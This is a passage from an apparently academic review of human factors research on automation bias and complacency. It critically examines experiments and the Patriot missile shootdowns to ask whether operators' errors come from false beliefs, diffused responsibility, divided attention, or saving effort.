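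Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, gave 42 students a task closer to factory work: searching 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred, and students moved a small window with the mouse to reveal them piece by piece, so the experimenters could record how much of each board a student had uncovered. About half the students worked alone. The others received boards on which a robotic arm called Panda had apparently already marked the defects. Panda marked all 72 defects in the first three blocks of images, then missed five of the 24 in the fourth.

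Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students working after Panda found 3.3. But both groups uncovered around 90% of each board, spent similar amounts of time on it, rated their effort similarly, and agreed that they felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with Panda kept up the movements of searching while paying less attention to what they saw.

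This is weaker evidence of loafing than it may appear. The difference in detection is significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The statistical comparison of effort left out the fourth block, the only one in which Panda missed anything. The students also signed up for one of two studies, advertised as "human–robot collaboration" or "visual inspection", so the groups may have differed from the start.

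A more basic problem is that the two groups differed in more than Panda's presence. By the fourth block, the students working after Panda had gone through 240 images with no unmarked defects, whereas the students working alone had been finding unmarked defects throughout. Panda had caught 72 defects out of 72, so students could reasonably have concluded that it hardly ever missed one, but that conclusion would have been wrong about the next 24. If they reasoned this way, they over-trusted Panda because its performance changed without warning, and a reduced sense of responsibility isn't needed to explain the result. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping the robot's record the same and varying whether students expected individual feedback, as the experiments with human crewmates did.

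A false belief about the division of labour is a poor explanation for the students' misses, because the experimenters told them that their job was to find the defects Panda had missed and remove any wrong marks. One student apparently misunderstood, since she put a second mark on every defect Panda had marked and found none of the five it missed. The experimenters excluded her from the analysis for not understanding the task. That was reasonable for a study of motivation, but it removed the only clear case of a participant misunderstanding the division of labour.

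### What the students said they had off-loaded

Skitka's flight simulator experiment, described earlier, had already linked errors to students' own reports about responsibility. After the last trial, the students who had used the automated aid rated how far it had "allowed me to off-load responsibility" for the gauges and for the points on the map. Skitka took these ratings as a measure of diffused responsibility. They correlated at 0.44 with omission errors and at 0.66 with commission errors. The second figure was the strongest correlation with errors of any answer on the questionnaire. Differences in the ratings could account statistically for about 44% (0.66 squared) of the variation in how many wrong directives students followed.

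The correlation does not establish that off-loading responsibility caused the errors, because several sequences of events would produce it. A student might have felt that the gauges were now the aid's responsibility, stopped reading them, and followed wrong directives as a result. Or she might have been so busy with the joystick that she seldom looked at the gauges, and later agreed that the aid had let her off-load responsibility for them because she remembered neglecting them. In that case, the feeling played no part in her behaviour. A student who liked the aid might also have relied on it more and rated it more generously on everything, which would help to explain why students who thought the aid had improved their accuracy also made more errors.

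The ambiguous wording adds to the difficulty. A student who agreed that an aid "allowed me to off-load responsibility" may have felt less answerable for the gauges, or may have meant only that the aid was doing some of the watching, as it was designed to do.

Asking the same question before the first trial would help, because later errors could not influence the answer. But conscientiousness might still explain why some students both felt more responsible and checked more. To establish the direction of causation, an experimenter has to change how responsible people are and see whether their errors change.

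### Making people answer for their work

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 181 people in five groups perform simulated flights with an automated aid. Participants in four of the groups knew they would have to justify their performance, each group on a different measure: overall performance, accuracy of responses, speed, or how well they tracked the target. The fifth group had nothing to justify. People who had to justify their overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but having to justify speed or tracking did not reduce errors.

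The experiment gives much better evidence of causal direction than the questionnaire does, because the experimenters varied accountability themselves. It also shows that errors can fall without anyone teaching the operators about the aid. If the students had followed wrong directives only because they misunderstood the aid, having to justify themselves should have made little difference. Accountability might have led them to study the aid more closely and understand it better, but then the poor understanding would have been partly a result of not caring enough to study it.

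Participants who expected to justify their speed or tracking were no more careful about the aid's mistakes, which makes it harder to say that accountability works by restoring a general sense of responsibility. A simpler explanation is that people put their effort into whatever they will have to defend. For example, an operator has a reason to check the gauges if she must explain her accuracy, or to watch the target if she must explain her tracking. The demand to justify accuracy may therefore have worked by giving participants a specific goal, and simply telling them to make accuracy their top priority might have had the same effect.

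That reading fits overall performance less well, because overall performance is not a specific goal. But it includes accuracy, so participants who expected questions about their overall performance had some reason to prepare for questions about mistakes. Separating the effect of goals from the effect of accountability would require another group with the same goal of accuracy but no need to justify the result to anyone.

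Professional pilots responded differently. In the simulator study with the false fire alarm, Mosier and colleagues also varied whether pilots had to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable performed better. Perhaps airline pilots already feel answerable for their aircraft, so an experimenter's request adds little. But the link between feeling accountable and performing better is again a correlation found afterwards, and pilots who knew they had flown well may have been more willing to call themselves accountable.

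### The moral buffer

A person who has to justify a decision must keep its consequences in mind, but a computer may make those consequences easier to put aside. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) calls this a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that lets people separate themselves ethically from their actions. She writes mainly about weapons but extends the idea to medical systems and any other interface through which people can harm someone.

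Cummings starts her argument with physical and emotional distance. An operator who fires a missile from a thousand miles away sees a screen instead of the people it hits. She supports this with Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an authority figure told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the victim, compared with 35% when the victim was out of sight and out of contact.

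People put in less effort when they work in groups, and Cummings thinks the computer probably becomes another member of the group, to which users can off-load responsibility as they would to a colleague. An interface that seems to have legitimate authority makes this worse, because a person can treat its recommendation as an order. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for people switching off their own moral objections to do something reprehensible. Cummings distinguishes this from the moral buffer, which is the device or procedure that makes disengagement easier.

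Cummings presents this as an argument and calls for more research on it. Her best evidence comes from Milgram's experiments, which concern distance between people. The participants took their orders from a human being, and those who could not see the victim had been told what the switches did as plainly as those who could. If anything, this suggests that a moral buffer does not require misunderstanding. An operator could know exactly how a targeting system works, how often it errs and who has to approve the strike, and still find approval easier because the consequences are far away.

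An operator who treats the computer as a group member may hold something like a false belief. A computer cannot share responsibility as a colleague can, because nobody can ask it to answer for the result. An operator who thinks it can is mistaken about what a computer is, and teaching her the system's error boundary would not correct that. An experiment on the buffer would need to hold the operator's knowledge and control constant, vary how much she sees of the consequences, and measure how responsible she feels and how carefully she checks.

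### Did the Patriot crews hand over responsibility?

The US Army's crews for Patriot, a missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, appear to have given up responsibility to a machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The system had classified one of the aircraft, a British Tornado, as a missile that homes in on radar, and the other, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile.

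The idea that the Patriot crews ceded responsibility goes back to John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on its study of the two shootdowns. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he defined automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance, said it led to poor monitoring and uncritical trust, and added that "control responsibility is ceded to the machine". He was describing automation bias in general, and although he applied the term to the Patriot crews, he gave no measurement of how responsible they felt.

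The Army report *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) instead describes an operator who switches Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic mode as "trading control to the computer". Trading control is the engineer Thomas Sheridan's term for a computer taking over from a person instead of working alongside them. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Switching modes therefore changes the operator's assigned role and likely causal contribution, regardless of how they feel about it.

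According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), the researchers read documents from the official inquiries, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, the Army's air defence base, and observed training and operations. These methods can show what crews had learned to do, but they are weak evidence of what someone felt at the moment of firing. The general who requested the study had also complained at the outset of operators' "absolute trust in automation", and Hawley had warned against Patriot's automatic mode since the early 1990s. Both may have been right, but they held these views before the study of the shootdowns began.

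The 2007 report does identify a false belief among Patriot's users, who thought the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Operational tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but operator training did not include this information. In the terms used here, users were wrong about the error boundary. Patriot's organisational culture also favoured "trusting the system without question", so a crew that let it fire was doing what the Army had taught it to do. Hawley warns against blaming the crews too much.

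Patriot units' actions between the two shootdowns suggest that people still cared about the decision to fire. After the Tornado was shot down, the units dropped their launchers to standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not engage anything. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before a launch. They took back part of the decision once they had learned where the system could fail.

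The new arrangement then contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries under his command were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

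If Hawley is right about the director's intentions, mode confusion, a kind of mistaken mental model, probably helped to cause this shootdown. The director thought people would still make the decision, so he had not handed it to the machine. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement.

### Judging one's own share

The Patriot director overestimated how much control people had over the launch. If operators generally make the opposite mistake and underestimate their own influence, that could explain why they feel less responsible. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer tested how well people judge their share in *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021). They measure a person's causal share by how unpredictable the final choice remains to someone who already knows the system's advice:

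human share = H(choice, given the advice) ÷ H(choice)

*H* stands for entropy, a measure of unpredictability. An operator who always follows the advice has a share of 0, because anyone who knows the advice can predict her choice. One who ignores it completely has a share of 1. Suppose a system recommends rejecting half of all boards, and the operator overrides one in ten recommendations, whether to accept or reject. Her choices have an entropy of 1 bit overall and about 0.47 bits given the advice, so her share is 47%. She would have the same share whether she overrode the system's mistakes or overrode recommendations at random, so the measure captures how much influence she had but not whether she used it well.

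In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer had people classify items with help from systems of different ability. The share of responsibility that the model predicted correlated strongly with both the share participants actually took and their own ratings of it. People generally knew how much they were contributing. But when they were poor at the task and the system was much better, they relied on it too little and took on more responsibility than was optimal, rather than handing it over.

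An operator whose system performs much better than she does may therefore be right to think that she contributes little, even if her job description gives her the final say. Telling her that she is in charge would change her formal role but not how much she contributes to the outcome.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) varied how many actions people could choose from. They asked 274 participants to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. For each emergency, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to select, depending on their group. In the first nine emergencies, the correct action was always among those left. In the tenth, every action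 led to a crash, and participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People with a single option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and understood less about it. A second option removed most of the effect, since the groups with two, four and six did not differ significantly. Participants with one option could reject it but did so in only about 3% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

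The participants who felt less responsible were right, because they had no choice that could have prevented the crash. Participants with several options could not have prevented it either, but they did not know that. For nine rounds one of their options had always worked, so they had good reason to think they had picked the wrong one. If anyone was mistaken about what they had contributed to the crash, it was these participants, who felt more responsible.

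It is less clear whether participants moved the responsibility onto the machine. Faas and colleagues state in their abstract that judgements of the AI system's responsibility did not change between conditions, but their results show a significant difference both overall and between the groups with one and six options. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly. The experiment did not test whether feeling less responsible makes people careless. Participants with one option decided faster, but they had less to decide, and they chose correctly more often because the system had removed all the wrong answers.

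People may also hand over responsibility because a machine gives them a convenient excuse. Faas and colleagues asked about responsibility only after a crash, when everyone had a motive to play down their part and those with one option could do so most believably. Skitka's students had less to excuse, because they received no feedback on their errors during the main trials and may not have known about many of them. To test for excuses, an experimenter could give everyone a single option, then have the drone land safely for half of them and crash for the rest. People who recognise how little control they had should claim as little responsibility for a landing as for a crash. If people take credit for landings but blame the system for crashes, they are making excuses, and a better understanding of the system would not stop them.

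## Can people who understand the system still make these errors?

An operator may know exactly how often her automation fails and still be looking elsewhere when it does. Several rival explanations of complacency and automation bias attribute such errors to divided attention, a reasonable decision about where to look, or the effort of checking. None of them requires the operator to believe anything false about the system.

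### Watching while doing something else

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

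Participants caught 33% of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. This difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the reliability varied.

Beliefs alone do not easily explain the effect of the extra tasks. A participant who wrongly concludes that the routine catches every malfunction is equally wrong whether or not she also has fuel to manage, yet participants with no other task missed almost nothing. The false belief could still contribute to the misses, because a participant who thinks the routine is perfect loses nothing by watching it when she has no other task, and may stop watching only when the fuel needs her attention.

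The effect of constant reliability supports the belief account more strongly. The comparison included constant reliability at both levels, so a better average record cannot fully explain why people watched the constant routine less well. They may have felt they knew what to expect from it. A person who sees the routine get worse and then recover learns that its recent record is a poor guide to the next ten minutes, and may become more cautious.

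But a change in the routine's performance could also draw people's attention without changing any settled belief. An experimenter could separate these two explanations by pausing the simulation halfway and asking participants how many of the next ten malfunctions the routine would catch, and how sure they were.

These participants dealt with repeated failures, whereas a real operator may go months without one. In a 1996 study, Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a session. About half the people who were also doing the manual tasks noticed the failure, and people were less likely to notice it if it came late in the session than if it came early. This difference fits both accounts, because as time passes without a failure, an operator has more reason to think the system reliable and is also more likely to have stopped paying attention.

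People's minds can wander from the display even when they have no other tasks. UC Santa Barbara reported on a study by Schooler and Casner in which pilots monitored a flight and periodically said what they were thinking about. Small tasks that came up during the flight sometimes caused pilots to miss events. When nothing interrupted them, they admitted to thinking about something unrelated up to half the time. Overall, they missed 25% of the altitude crossings they were supposed to monitor.

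Pilots know why altitude matters, so teaching them about it would probably not help. The pilots' results look worse than those of the participants who only had to monitor for malfunctions, perhaps because more frequent events kept those participants alert. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and report that simple practice does not overcome it.

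### When looking less often is the right policy

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to researchers inferring complacency from missed failures. An operator with several displays to watch has to look away from each of them most of the time, and it makes sense to check least often the one that rarely shows a problem. If she misses a problem on that display because she was looking at another, the miss doesn't prove that she was complacent or had a false belief. A critic has to show that she checked the display less often than she should have, which requires a standard for how often to check. Moray and Inagaki called monitoring that meets this standard "eutactic".

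A simplified calculation shows how a well-informed operator could miss every failure. Suppose that a fault appears on a gauge for ten seconds and then disappears. If the operator looks at the gauge every *T* seconds, where *T* is at least 10, her chance of catching the fault is 10/*T*. Let *f* be the number of faults per hour that the automation misses, *C* the cost of missing one, and *k* the cost of a look. Compared with never looking, she gains

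gain per hour = (10 × *f* × *C* − 3,600 × *k*) ÷ *T*

The gain is positive only if *f* × *C* is greater than 360 × *k*. With one fault an hour, looking is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 360 times as bad as a look. If it is only 200 times as bad, the best policy is never to look at the gauge, and an operator who knows all these figures will miss every fault. This is the checking rule described earlier, applied to a display she has to keep returning to.

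Now suppose a miss does as much harm as 500 looks, so she should look every ten seconds. If a second task then doubles the harm done by each look away from her other work, a miss is only as bad as 250 looks, and she should stop looking. The extra task produces the pattern that Parasuraman and colleagues found without changing what she believes. Real monitoring is less all-or-nothing, because the more often she looks, the more each additional look disrupts her other work.

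Researchers who need a standard for how often operators should check a reading have often used sampling theory, which engineers developed for recording signals. To reconstruct a reading that rises and falls once every 20 seconds, one has to sample it at least twice per cycle, or about every ten seconds. This rate depends only on how fast the reading changes. It does not account for how much other work the operator has or how serious it would be to miss a change, so an operator who looks less often than the theory requires may be behaving sensibly.

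Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to answer this objection by assigning a cost to the operator's looking strategy. They modelled a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated, then applied the model to data from earlier experiments. The best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, as would happen in the calculation above if both levels of reliability fell on the same side of the threshold. Under this model, people who used constant, highly reliable automation were therefore not justified in watching it differently, and their monitoring was more "expensive" than other participants'.

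Their monitoring also became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this inconsistent with complacency, presumably because the monitoring of people who were growing complacent should have got worse as the automation kept working. It looks more like they were learning to divide their attention. But their monitoring was still inefficient, and some of them may have been complacent if complacency is defined against a standard for monitoring. We cannot tell from the model whether any of them had a false belief.

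*Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation* (Jokinen et al., 2021) similarly assumes that drivers consider the probable consequences before they switch between the road and another task. It cites a 1993 model in which drivers look away from the road for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, depending on the traffic. A driver who looks away for 1.5 seconds on an empty road may judge the risk correctly and still fail to notice a deer.

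The rational-monitoring argument gives good reason not to call every missed failure complacency. The operator's mental model still matters, though, because an operator who badly underestimates *f* may look too rarely. The argument also does little to explain why someone looks at the correct display and still gets the answer wrong.

### Opening the display without taking it in

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gives the full account of experiments in which people who understood the system still made these errors. In the first, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. They had learned to identify and manage its faults in a 4.5-hour session and had passed a test. Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds, so the log recorded which readings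 each student had opened.

Fourteen students diagnosed the faults themselves. The other 42 had an automated aid that proposed a diagnosis and, in some versions, also listed or carried out the repair. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid was right about the first 18 faults of the main trials and wrong about the 19th.

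Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without it misdiagnosed the same fault. The number of errors did not differ significantly with how much of the repair the aid handled. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, and the other seven had skipped some.

While the aid was right, students who would later accept its wrong diagnosis spent about as long on each reading as those who would reject it. When the aid was wrong, only the students who caught the error slowed down. Students who had noticed that the readings contradicted the aid and were deciding which to believe would probably have slowed down too. Manzey and colleagues therefore suggest that the students who missed the error did not notice the contradiction, and compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something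 they are looking straight at.

The comparison is weaker as evidence of a cause. The successful students probably slowed down because they had noticed the contradiction, so the times help identify who noticed it but don't explain why the others missed it. A student could also have seen the reading and dismissed it very quickly.

Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the automated aid, then asked which readings the student had opened and what these had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, and nine of them had never seen the aid fail before. Six of the 11 had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. The remaining student knew about all the contradictory readings but followed the aid anyway,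 and he could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

Five students are too few to estimate how common each kind of error is. But three of the four who misreported the readings remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, which would have fitted the aid's wrong diagnosis. The flow had actually been much lower. These students resemble the pilots who remembered a second sign of fire that had not been there. After the first experiment, Manzey and colleagues thought it unlikely that students had interpreted the readings to suit the aid, because the students were well trained and the contradiction was clear. These false memories make that explanation more plausible than the researchers thought. A student who expects a normal reading may see one, or may later fill in a reading she barely looked at.

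Such an expectation would be a kind of belief, but not necessarily a mistaken one about the aid. After a run of correct diagnoses, it is reasonable to expect the next one to be correct. A student could know that the aid is wrong one time in 20, expect it to be right this time, and misread the gauge.

Other experiments suggest that people also come to accept wrong advice in other ways. In two 2008 studies by Bahner and colleagues, also with a simulated life-support system, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not checked it fully. The problem affects professionals as well as students. In a 2007 flight-simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, pilots looked at the indicator showing the automation's mode and still made a mode error, so a clear display can prevent mode confusion only if the pilot takes in what it shows.

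### Saving effort or deferring to the machine

Jovchevski and colleagues connect their distinction between weak and strong automation bias to two explanations. In the cognitive-heuristic account, which fits the weak form, people use an automated cue instead of searching because they tend to minimise mental effort. In the over-trust account, people give the automation more authority than it deserves. Over-trust could lead someone not to check at all, but it especially helps explain the strong form, in which an operator knows about the contrary evidence and follows the automation anyway.

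The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues gives some support to the effort-saving account. Students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when two were enough to verify a diagnosis, and 93.1% when they needed three or four. When verification also required intervening in the system to see how it responded, they completed 91.1% of the steps. On these hardest checks, students whose aid carried out the repairs completed fewer steps than the other students. Most of them opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions.

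However, over time the students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening nearly all the essential ones. That looks like the efficient monitoring Moray and Inagaki had in mind. The two accounts differ on what should happen when errors have more serious consequences. A rational monitor should then check more, as people did when Skitka's group made them justify their accuracy. Someone who accepts the aid's answer out of habit may respond less to higher stakes than to a button that makes checking easier.

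People also skip checks when they have little else to do. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study by Lyell and others in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated electronic prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice. One reason given for the commission errors was that students looked up less of the information that could verify the advice. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in other single tasks, such as interpreting heart traces with computer help. Automation bias therefore doesn't require competing tasks, even if they make complacency much worse.

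Evidence of strong automation bias is harder to interpret. The pathologists studied by Rosbach's group replaced their own estimate with a contradictory one from the AI in 67 of 560 cases. This improved the answer in 29 cases and worsened it in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias, but they also consider the objection that experts who are unsure of their own answer may be right to defer to a good system.

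One reply is that the operator's self-confidence plays no part in calibration, so it cannot determine whether she trusts the system too much. In a hypothetical case, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent gig workers, yet he accepts the rating because the system has usually been accurate.

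The loan officer knows the error boundary but fails to use that knowledge. Given what he knew, his deference was a mistake even if the applicant later defaulted. Nothing suggests that the pathologists knew where their AI system was likely to fail, and relying on it may have been sensible on average, so their 38 bad exchanges may not all have been unreasonable decisions. The loan officer is imaginary, so his case illustrates only how strong automation bias could persist despite a correct mental model.

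A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and others gives stronger evidence that people act against their own assessment. Participants in a trust game judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate, then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player was very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% when advice labelled as from an AI encouraged them to cooperate. Advice labelled as from an expert had no significant effect.

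A general willingness to take advice cannot explain that difference, because the expert's advice should then have worked too. The participants seem to have believed something about AI that made its advice more persuasive. In Skitka's written scenarios, people who knew how reliable the computer and the gauges were showed no overall preference for the computer. Strong automation bias may therefore depend more than other forms on what people think of the system, although it was rare among the students in the life-support simulation.

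The classification also does not cover the four students who opened every reading but misreported what they had seen. They do not fit the weak form, because they consulted the evidence, or the strong form, because they were not aware that it contradicted the aid. Deference to the aid therefore cannot explain their errors.

### What if only the beliefs changed?

The explanations make different predictions about an operator who learns the system's true failure rate while her workload, her display and the time and effort needed for checking stay the same.

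| Explanation | If the system fails more often than she thought | If it fails less often than she thought |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | She gives its advice less weight and makes fewer commission errors | She gives its advice more weight, including when it is wrong |
| Divided attention | Little change | Little change |
| Rational monitoring | She looks more often, if the new rate makes looking worthwhile | She may look less often and miss more failures |
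| Effort-saving | Little change until checking becomes easier | Little change |
| Looking without registering | She may open more readings but still fail to take them in | Little change |

The last column applies to Skitka's flight-simulator students, who underrated their aid. If they were monitoring rationally, learning how reliable it really was would have given them a reason to check the gauges less. They would then have missed more of the aid's failures, but that might have been sensible if it left them more attention for the target. An organisation that counted only missed failures would conclude that accurate information had made them worse operators.

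Learning the error boundary, meaning which cases the automation tends to get wrong, can help somewhat even if the attention and effort-saving accounts are right, because an operator who knows it needs fewer checks. She still has to take in each reading she opens. She may read more carefully if she expects a particular diagnosis to be wrong, but Manzey and colleagues did not test this, since each student in their first experiment saw only one wrong diagnosis.

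Telling people that a system is less reliable than they think also warns them to pay attention, so a drop in errors afterwards doesn't show that their new belief caused it. A better test would correct an overestimate in one group and an underestimate in another, and give both the same reminder to check. If errors fall in the first group and rise in the second, people's beliefs about reliability are affecting what they do. If errors fall equally in both, the reminder probably caused the drop.

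## Does correcting the mental model reduce the errors?

If misunderstanding a system causes these errors, correcting the misunderstanding should reduce them. Experiments that teach people about a system test this claim more directly than questionnaires do, because the experimenter decides who learns what before any errors happen. But a lesson rarely changes only what people believe. It also reminds them to stay alert and may give them practice, which can reduce errors on its own.

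### Warning people about the errors

Skitka compared three versions of the training for her flight simulator in an experiment with 144 students, 48 flying alone and 96 in pairs. As before, she told everyone that the automated aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map could not. She told one group that they could check the aid's directives and a second group that they must. The third group also had to check, but she warned them that people tend to rely too much on such aids. She also described omission and commission errors to this group and explained how to avoid both.

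| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Students could check | 3.84 |
| Students must check | 3.31 |
| Students must check, and learned about the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every directive, but this made no significant difference. Adding a second crew member, who helped watch for events while working through multiplication problems, made no significant difference either. None of Skitka's interventions reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

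Skitka concluded that the lesson about errors worked and the order to check did not. Her figures support this less firmly than she suggests. The third group differed from the second only in hearing the lesson, so the lesson accounts for a drop of 0.72 directives (3.31 − 2.59). She reports that difference as statistically significant, but if each group had 32 crews, her standard deviations make it only about 1.5 times its standard error, which could easily be chance. The total drop of 1.25 from the order and the lesson together is three times its standard error, so it is much less likely to be chance.

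The lesson also may not have corrected anyone's mental model of the aid. All three groups had the same facts about what the aid could get wrong, and what the third group learned was how operators behave when they have such an aid.

The lesson may have failed to reduce omissions because nothing on the screen prompts a student to check the gauges when the aid gives no directive. A directive would give her an occasion to remember the lesson. Without one, she has to keep checking throughout the flight while the joystick takes most of her attention, and knowing what an omission error is doesn't reduce the attention the joystick needs.

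A similar study of professional pilots, published by Mosier, Skitka and two others in 2001, found no effect of training on either kind of error. Pilots spend years learning to compare one instrument with another, so a short lesson may have added little. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is correct if it means that training cannot eliminate the bias, since even Skitka's best-trained students followed 43% of the wrong directives. But it is too strong if it means that training has no effect, because training did reduce commission errors among students.

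*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment in which participants selected job applicants with the help of an AI-based dashboard. Some received only general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and some learned that they were responsible for the decision. Participants who were told about the errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly, but those who were told about their responsibility did not, contrary to what the researchers expected.

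More thorough checking was correlated with better choices of applicant. The result for responsibility does not necessarily conflict with the accountability experiment described earlier, in which people made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their accuracy. Being told that a decision is yours is different from expecting to have to justify it, and most people choosing between applicants presumably already know that the choice is theirs.

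### Letting people see the automation fail

Before they flew, all of Skitka's students had heard that the aid could fail. Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin tested whether seeing failures in training does more than hearing about them. Their participants used a version of the simulated life-support system described earlier, with an aid that raised alarms and proposed diagnoses. In one experiment, everyone heard that the aid might fail, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still less than the task required. When the aid reported no fault, they looked at the system no more often than the others.

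Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tried the reverse with 23 engineering students. They warned all the students about failures and told them to cross-check the aid. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for one group and none for the other. Every diagnosis it gave either group was correct. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

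| In the test | Students who had only heard the warning | Students who had also seen missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The warning alone did little to prepare students for the first missed fault. By the second, the two groups performed almost equally well, so the group that was only warned seems to have learned from one failure during the test what the other group had learned in training. This agrees with the experiments on language models, where people became more careful with a bad model only if they could see its mistakes.

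Seeing missed faults did not change how students handled diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of all the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with no difference between the groups.

This pattern suggests the students had concluded that the alarm was unreliable but the diagnosis was sound. If the missed faults had simply startled them into paying attention, or lowered their opinion of the aid as a whole, they should have checked its diagnoses more carefully too. Their conclusion was sensible, since every diagnosis in training had been right, and it proved wrong only when the aid made its first bad diagnosis. Together, the two experiments are some of the best evidence that beliefs about where a system fails affect what people check.

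These results are uncertain, partly because the percentages come from about ten students in each group. Bahner and colleagues also had the students who encountered missed faults record every fault they found, and gave them feedback on their performance. These students therefore practiced finding faults without an alarm, which may have improved their skill without changing their beliefs. In an earlier experiment, Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray found that distrust of one function of a system spread to others, so people may not always distinguish between functions as clearly as these students did.

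Even well-designed training that exposes people to automation failures would not prevent every error, because about one in five of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had first opened every reading they needed to reject it.

### Explaining how the system works

In their writing experiment, Rismani and colleagues tested a different kind of knowledge. They recruited 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants and randomly assigned them to watch one of two videos. The first, four minutes long, taught a functional model, meaning how to use the assistant. The second, nine minutes long, taught the same material and added a structural model, meaning how the assistant works: a language model generates likely continuations of the text, and the program filters them before showing any.

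Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. The researchers had set the assistant to put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions. They expected people with the structural model to steer the assistant better, accept fewer flawed suggestions and write letters with fewer mistakes.

The longer video taught people more about how the assistant works, according to a short quiz before the task. But the people who watched it made more errors per word in their letters than the other group, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67), and accepted more flawed suggestions per word. Otherwise, the groups requested, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates, and raters found their letters equally relevant, clear and suitable in tone.

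This is too little evidence to conclude that understanding makes people careless. The comparison of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and Rismani and colleagues did not correct it for multiple tests. When they measured flawed suggestions as a share of all those accepted, the difference was not significant (p = 0.084). In their pilot study of eight people, the difference was reversed, with flawed suggestions making up 11% of those accepted by people with the structural model and 22% of those accepted by the others.

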